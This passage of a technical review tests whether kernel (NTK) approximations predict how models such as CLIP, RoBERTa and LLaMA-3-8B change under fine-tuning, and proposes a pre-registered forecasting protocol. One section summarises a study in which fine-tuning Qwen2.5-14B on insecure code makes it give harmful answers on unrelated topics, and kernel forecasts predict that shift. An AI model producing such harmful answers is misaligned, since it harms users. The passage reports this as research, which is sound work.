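| Linear model trained directly | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Share of the gain in the linearization test | 47% | 54% | 61% |

The estimates could be off by several points. The estimate for ViT-B/16 puts the linear model slightly ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning always scores highest in the charts. Still, the shares are close to the 50% cut-off that Malladi and colleagues used, so by their standard the larger CLIP models might pass the test that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say they fail.

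With CLIP, as on MPQA and on TREC with Adam, the kernel fit did much better than the linearization test. The remaining gap might be slightly smaller if the learning rate, which was the same for both methods, had been tuned for the linear model.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger models stay closer to the kernel because each weight has to change less. That can't explain the difference between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have the same width and depth and nearly the same number of weights, but differ in how finely they divide the image. A simpler possibility is that the better models had less to learn, since accuracy before fine-tuning also rises from left to right in the table.

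The text-derived layer seems to matter too. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet's fixed list of classes needed a new random output layer for each task, and its linear model performed worse on single tasks than ordinary fine-tuning. The linear model also performed worse on most of the language tasks when no prompt was used.

### What happens as the data grows

A gap measured at one dataset size can mislead, because which method is better may depend on the size. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the test error falls as data is added. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. The error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images, so a larger β means extra data helps more.

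| Predictor | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 39% |
| eNTK at the random starting weights | 0.185 | 35% |
| eNTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 21% |
| eNTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 20% |

The kernels in the last two rows are the closest to a pretrained kernel, and they gain the least from more data. This may be partly because they came from networks that had already learned the task, which left less error to remove. But a kernel taken after training on n images and fitted to those same images performed about as well as the network. A fixed kernel falls behind because its gradient features don't improve with further data, as the network's do.

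For the language tasks, the same calculation with Malladi and colleagues' average 16-shot and 512-shot SGD scores with a prompt gives a β of 0.19 for fine-tuning and 0.11 for the kernel on MNLI, 0.22 and 0.14 on SNLI, and 0.56 and 0.38 on TREC. Fine-tuning gained more from extra data on all three, even on TREC, where the gap in percentage points shrank. These three tasks had the largest gaps at 64-shot, so the others may well differ.

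Vyas and colleagues also followed the kernel through a training run on 64,000 images. For about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data, the network and its linear approximation behaved alike and the kernel barely improved, so anyone who stopped after 100 batches would have concluded that this network was in the kernel regime. After that, the network and its approximation behaved differently, and the kernel improved at a steady rate on logarithmic scales until the 32nd pass, when the network had fitted over 95% of its training images.

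Changing the learning rate also changed the network's β, which was 0.333 at three times the original rate and 0.262 at a tenth of it. The learning rate did not affect the kernels.

The theory for random weights requires the network to be much wider than the number of training examples. RoBERTa-base is 768 units wide, while a two-class, 16-shot task has 32 training examples and MNLI at 512-shot has 1,536. Ordinary fine-tuning sets have tens of thousands of examples, far too many for almost any model to meet the condition. There is no such rule for when the kernel approximation holds or fails with pretrained weights, so the width condition is a reason for caution about larger datasets but can't predict whether the results will carry over to them.

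Later results suggest that pretraining closes much of the gap between the linear model and ordinary training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their comparison with randomly initialized networks. For ViT-B/32, the linear model averaged 27.8% accuracy and ordinary training 48.5%, a gap of about 21 points, compared with roughly 4 when both started from CLIP's weights. For the largest network, the linear model did better than ordinary training, at 24.8% versus 18.0%. The researchers attribute this network's poor results to overfitting.

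### Small weight changes in LLaMA-3-8B

The CLIP results suggest that CLIP models do not fine-tune in the linear regime, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) restates this conclusion. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the opposite view, that fine-tuning largely stays linear because it hardly moves the weights. This is a common argument for the kernel regime.

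To support their argument, Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter text-generating model from 2024, for one pass through BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each group of weights they computed the drift ‖W − W₀‖/‖W₀‖, the size of the change relative to that of the pretrained weights. The mean drift stayed below 0.011 in every group and below 0.008 for the whole model. The attention layers' value and output matrices drifted most, by 0.009 to 0.011, and the query and key matrices least, by 0.002 to 0.005.

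The paper's main text says that small drift in the weights verifies the kernel regime. The appendix more carefully calls it "only indirect evidence for linearity", because a small change in the weights can still rotate the kernel.

The two-weight network f = abx shows that weight drift, the size of the weight change divided by the length of the whole weight vector, can be small even when the kernel changes a lot. Fine-tuning the network from slope 1 to slope 4 doubles both weights and gives a kernel distance of 3.0. Adding 40,000 weights of size 1 that have no effect on this task leaves the changes in the output and the kernel exactly the same. But the length of the weight vector becomes about 200 while the weight change is still √2, so the drift is 0.7%.

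A change can also be concentrated in one direction. For example, a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the size of LLaMA-3-8B's query matrices, can be scaled so that it roughly preserves the length of a typical input. A rank-one change to this matrix with a drift of 1% can alter the output by 64% of the input's length for inputs in one direction, without changing the output for inputs at right angles to it. Pretrained matrices are not random, but fine-tuning with LoRA works well at rank 8, so concentrated changes are plausible.

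The optimiser also keeps drift small, whatever happens to the outputs. Adam typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the peak learning rate in these runs was 0.00002, so a single pass through a modest dataset can produce only a little drift.

Kowsher and Chen give another reason to doubt drift as a guide, although they don't use it that way. Their method trains on a chosen number of positions in the text. Training on all positions instead of 10 increased drift on BoolQ by less than 25% in every group. In a separate experiment, they trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and tested the model on four other benchmarks. Accuracy on those benchmarks fell by an average of 0.1 points after training on 10 positions and 6.6 points after training on all of them. The drift and accuracy figures come from different datasets,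 but a modest increase in drift apparently went with a large change in behaviour.

They also compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity. These kernels are computed from hidden activations rather than gradients, so the comparison measures change in the hidden features. On BoolQ, with training on 100 positions, the similarity was above 0.95 at all four layers and five positions they checked. On ARC-Challenge it was lower, between 0.92 and 0.97. Nearly all of that change came in the first pass through the data, and the similarity moved by an average of 0.0015 over the next three passes.

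This is the best evidence here that longer training of a text-generating model need not keep changing its hidden layers. Vyas and colleagues did see steady change, but they started from random weights and judged the kernel by its test error. The kernel can also change in a way that matters while its cosine similarity stays high. In the earlier example, the part of the kernel that separates the classes quadrupled, yet the cosine similarity would be above 0.999.

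That concern is realistic for these models. Kowsher and Chen found that the largest eigenvalue of their kernels made up between 19% and 67% of the sum of the eigenvalues, so a few directions can dominate the comparison. They describe the kernel analysis as a guide to design, not an exact account of fine-tuning.

### Other text-generating models

In their condition-number experiment on GPT-2 and OPT-125M, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used LoRA to train the key matrices in three layers for ten passes through the data.

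| Model | Task | Accuracy | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 71.0 | 83 |
| GPT-2 | IMDb | 87.4 | 36 |
| GPT-2 | Yelp | 87.6 | 35 |
| OPT-125M | SST-2 | 64.8 | 910 |
| OPT-125M | CoLA | 69.1 | 720 |
| OPT-125M | IMDb | 70.0 | 210 |
| OPT-125M | Yelp | 82.1 | 310 |

These results provide little evidence about kernel behaviour, because they include neither the accuracy of a kernel fit nor the distance from the linear approximation. Some of the models also seem to have learned very little. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA's validation set are labelled acceptable, so OPT-125M would have scored about the same by giving every sentence that label. The order of IMDb and Yelp on GPT-2 is based on condition numbers of 36 and 35, and choosing a different set of 32 training examples can change the condition number by more than that difference.

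Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether the kernel can predict which training examples help in fine-tuning. They estimated each example's Shapley value, the average change in test accuracy from adding that example to subsets of the training data. They did this once by fine-tuning BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, with Adam on each subset, and once with kernel fits. On 500 training examples, the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.70 on SST-2, 0.57 on MR, 0.84 on MRPC and 0.78 on RTE. A method that uses less compute by fine-tuning for only one pass had correlations of 0.28 to 0.68.

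The agreement was better on the two tasks that compare sentences than on film reviews, even though the kernel's accuracy is usually closer to fine-tuning's on the reviews. When a model already classifies reviews well, each extra example changes little, so noise may hide the agreement. Each correlation also comes from only three trials of 50 examples each.

The team then applied the method to Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA. Removing the examples that the kernel rated most helpful lowered the fine-tuned model's performance faster than removing those chosen by other methods, most clearly on RTE. So the kernel contains useful information about fine-tuning a much larger text-generating model, but the experiment did not test whether it matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

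### Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

All the measurements above come from supervised training on tasks with known, mostly short answers. Developers also train language models to respond to instructions at length, to prefer some replies to others, and to maximize a reward. The kernel mathematics changes in each case, so the classification results may not carry over.

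Instruction tuning usually raises the log-probability of a reference reply, and the gradient of that log-probability shrinks as the model improves. With two possible answers, the gradient of one answer's log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 and the gradients of the raw scores don't change, that answer's kernel entry with itself still falls by a factor of 81, and kernel distance would show a large change. Measuring on the raw scores avoids this, but the measurement is much larger for long replies.

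In preference training, the argument that a good pretrained model needs only small updates can fail at the first step. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method, has the loss −log S(βm), where S is the logistic function, m is how much the model's preference for the better reply has grown since training began, and β is a chosen constant, unrelated to the β above. At the start m is zero for every pair, so the derivative of the loss with respect to m has size β/2, even if the model already ranks the two replies correctly. In plain gradient descent, a small β shrinks every update equally, but Adam largely cancels this factor.

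Reinforcement learning raises a further problem because the model generates its own training examples. The kernel can still describe one step. If the model earns a reward for a reply, the inner product of gradients shows how the log-probability of any other reply changes. But the next batch of replies comes from the changed model, so even if the score gradients stayed fixed, there would be no fixed set of training examples and labels to put into the regression formula. A forecast would require simulating the whole run with the linear model.

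The earlier studies of features and circuits indirectly suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes change a model's internals less than supervised fine-tuning does. But those studies did not measure the kernel, so a kernel fit could still fail on the same runs.

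## How to test the forecast properly

A short search of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no study that recorded a kernel-based forecast before fine-tuning and then checked it against changes inside the model. The search did not cover forums, so an informal test may exist.

Several studies come close to testing the forecast. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel before training, but compared it only with loss and accuracy. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the kernel's cosine similarity while two 8-billion-parameter models trained, so it measured change using the kernel itself.

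### The closest existing test

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a related forecast on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf took a set of prompts on such topics and defined each prompt's margin as the log-probability of a harmful reply minus that of a harmless one. The forecast was the inner product of the margin's gradient and the direction of Adam's first training step, which amounts to a batch version of the asymmetric sign kernel.

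Nadaf then fine-tuned with three seeds and measured the margins at six checkpoints, up to step 375. Across 75 groups of prompts, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. The two were already correlated at step 20.

However, the forecasts barely depended on the training data. Nadaf also trained on the same code presented as teaching material, and the forecast for each dataset predicted the changes from the other nearly as well as it predicted its own. The forecasts mostly identified prompts on which the margin moves easily. They also predicted changes in the model's output, so the result doesn't show that a kernel can forecast new internal features.

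A test of that claim would have six steps:

1. Choose tasks whose outcomes nobody involved knows.
2. Fix the prompt, optimiser, learning rate and number of examples.
3. Write down the forecast and its threshold.
4. Fine-tune with several random seeds.
5. Measure internal change by a method that does not use the kernel.
6. Count the hits, false alarms and misses.

### Why the 14 published tasks can't be the test

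The results of Malladi and colleagues can suggest a threshold but not test it. At 64-shot, TREC was the only task with a kernel distance above 2.0, so any rule that flags only TREC gets every task right. One such rule flags tasks where the kernel fit scores below 84% of the fine-tuned score, another flags tasks where the pretrained model scores below 30%, and a third flags tasks with at least six classes. All three are right on 14 of 14 tasks at 64-shot and 13 of 14 at 16-shot.

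Even a meaningless measure has a 1 in 7 chance of ranking TREC first or last, and so of separating it perfectly from the rest. Someone who tried ten unrelated measures could expect one or two to do this.

The researchers should draw new tasks at random from a large public collection, after removing the 14 tasks and close relatives such as other sets of film reviews. Drawing at random stops the forecaster from favouring tasks that look easy to predict.

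### Fixing the set-up and recording the forecast

Researchers must finalize the prompt before computing the kernel, because removing two words from the SST-2 prompt created a gap of almost 10 points. If they want to test whether unnatural prompts cause gaps, they should also rate how natural the prompts are before then.

Malladi and colleagues picked the learning rate by validation score, but a forecaster can't know in advance which rate will score best. Choosing one rate on other tasks and keeping it for the whole test avoids this problem.

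*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of what further training does to fine-tuned models, is a good example of how to record predictions. Before each experiment, the researchers registered the design, the numerical thresholds and what each possible result would mean for their claims. They then listed every outcome, including failed predictions such as one that a model would score within 5 of another, when it actually scored 12.6 lower.

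Nadaf recommends checking beforehand that a measure can reach its threshold. With Adam, the average kernel distance did not reach the threshold of 2.0 on any published task, so a forecast that the kernel would change was almost bound to fail. The measure of internal change needs a similar check on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a new feature.

The record should also list what information the forecaster used. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) separates what is known before training from what a trial run reveals. It treats the result of fine-tuning as random even when the model, data and optimiser are fixed, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. If three out of five runs on a task build new features, a single yes-or-no forecast for that task can be right about at most three of them.

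### Measuring change across seeds

Extra fine-tuning seeds matter most for borderline models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned them on a new task. They repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each. The models that had generalized well or badly kept doing so, and only those near the boundary between the two varied much.

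Runs with different seeds can also reach the same behaviour through different mechanisms. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) trained small networks from scratch with 32 seeds per task, and no two seeds produced the same circuit. Fine-tuning runs may differ less because they share their starting weights. Still, the test should check whether each run built something the pretrained model lacked, without requiring all runs to build the same thing.

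In that study, circuits also kept changing after test accuracy had risen. The networks took a median of 350 further steps to complete half of this reorganisation and between 1,250 and 1,850 to complete 90%. The researchers should therefore choose the measurement step in advance.

The outcome could be any of the earlier measures that doesn't use gradients. Comparing circuits also requires each circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports that its circuits were more than 80% faithful on most tasks; the lowest figure was 77.5%, on addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. Whoever measures the outcome should not know which tasks the forecaster flagged.

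Adding a fine-tuning run that penalizes changes to the hidden features would help separate tasks that need changed features from tasks where the features merely drift. Yang and Park fine-tuned models that had learned about the positions of cities to compute angles between them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median model scored 89% on the kinds of examples it had trained on, while accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the hidden representation. Accuracy on the familiar kinds of examples ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that generalized well tended to score higher. Many of the others had apparently fitted the task by reshaping their features.

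### Scoring against simple baselines

A flag is a hit if fine-tuning builds new features and a false alarm if it doesn't. A miss is an unflagged task where fine-tuning builds new features. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of flags, and recall is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

Yang and Park's results show how to read these numbers, although they measured generalization rather than internal change. Only 15 of the 278 models (5.4%) generalized well. A linear probe, a classifier trained on frozen activations, ranked the models before fine-tuning. Its top tenth contained 7 of the 15, for a precision of about 25% and a recall of 47%. That is far better than chance, but three quarters of the models in that tenth did not generalize well. The tenth with the lowest pretraining loss contained only 2 of the 15, about as many as a random tenth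 would.

A kernel forecast has to beat several simpler ones:

- **The base rate.** If 80% of the tasks lead to new features, flagging every task gives 80% precision.
- **Zero-shot accuracy,** the pretrained model's score before any training. A task the model already does well may need neither a kernel correction nor new features, so a small kernel gap there adds no information.
- **A linear probe.** If it does well, the hidden layer already contains what the task needs.
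- **A small trial run.** *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts fine-tuned performance from statistics of the dataset and a short run. A forecaster who does a trial run could also measure internal change in that run directly.

The linear probe may be the hardest baseline to beat. In the earlier network f = a(w·x), the kernel fit was perfect even though fine-tuning replaced the only hidden feature. A probe on that hidden unit, which computes x₁, can't predict x₂ at all, so its failure would have correctly indicated feature learning. A probe also takes less compute than the kernel because it needs no gradients.

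Only tasks where the kernel and a baseline make different forecasts can show which is better. If the two were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the kernel about 3% of the time, so a convincing result needs at least five.

### How many cases a test needs

If the true precision is p, the chance that all n flags are correct is pⁿ. When all n are correct, setting pⁿ to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on precision, 0.05^(1/n). The last column shows how much a single false alarm lowers this bound.

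| Flags | Lower bound, all correct | Lower bound, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |

The 90% rule flagged 3 of the 14 published tasks. At that rate, getting 30 flags would take about 140 tasks. The researchers could save compute by fine-tuning on all 30 flagged tasks but only a random 30 of the other 110. Suppose fine-tuning produced new features on 27 of the flagged tasks and 3 of the sampled unflagged ones. The researchers would then estimate that the rule missed 11 of the 110 unflagged tasks, for an estimated recall of 27/38, or 71%.

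These bounds assume independent cases, but tasks from one family are not independent. MNLI and SNLI have the same prompt, the same label words and nearly the same question. If the flags on these two tasks are always right or wrong together, correct flags on TREC, MNLI and SNLI count as two cases, and the bound falls from 37% to 22%. Five training samples of one task also don't count as five independent cases.

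A common rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flags per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With 30 flags in six families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 flags are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. The bound then drops from 90% to 74%.

Shuffling the forecasts among tasks of the same family would expose the problem Nadaf found. If the shuffled forecasts are as accurate as the real ones, the kernel only provides information about the task's family.

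### A model forecast report

The task and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry recorded before the full runs |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a contract clause lets the customer cancel early |
| Family | Legal texts, with no other task in the test |
| Model and prompt | RoBERTa-base, with "Cancelling early is ___." after the clause; label words "allowed" and "forbidden" |
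| Full runs | 64 examples per class, SGD, learning rate 0.001, batches of 4, 4,096 steps, five seeds |
| Trial runs | Five complete runs on 16 other examples per class, with average accuracy 80% |
| Kernel fit on the trial examples | 71% on test clauses, 98% on training clauses |
| Kernel forecast | New features, because the fit is more than 5 points behind the trial runs |
| Zero-shot forecast | No new features, because accuracy is 68% and the cut-off is 60% |
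| Linear-probe forecast | New features, because the probe scores 69%, more than 5 points behind the trial runs |
| Internal measure | Share of the variation in layer 8's activations that lies outside the pretrained model's 50 main directions, on 1,000 new clauses |
| Control | 19 equally long runs that continue the original word-filling training on contract clauses |
| Penalised runs | The five full runs repeated with a penalty on changes to layer 8, at a strength chosen on other tasks |

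The internal measure counts as raised if it is higher in the task run than in all 19 control runs. If training on the task had no effect beyond that of the control training, this would happen in a single task run with probability 1 in 20.

| Result | Score | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| In at least four seeds, the measure is raised and the penalty costs at least 5 points of accuracy | Hit | Concluding that fine-tuning relied on new hidden features in this set-up, by this measure. It favours the kernel over zero-shot accuracy but not over the linear probe. |
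| In at least four seeds, the measure is raised but the penalty costs less than 5 points | False alarm | Concluding that the features changed although the task didn't require it |
| In at least four seeds, the measure is not raised | False alarm | Looking for another cause of the gap, such as stronger use of existing features |
| Any other mixture | False alarm, listed separately as undecided | No conclusion about the features, and more seeds in a later test |

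A hit here would be very weak evidence for the method, because one correct flag gives a lower bound on precision of only 5%.
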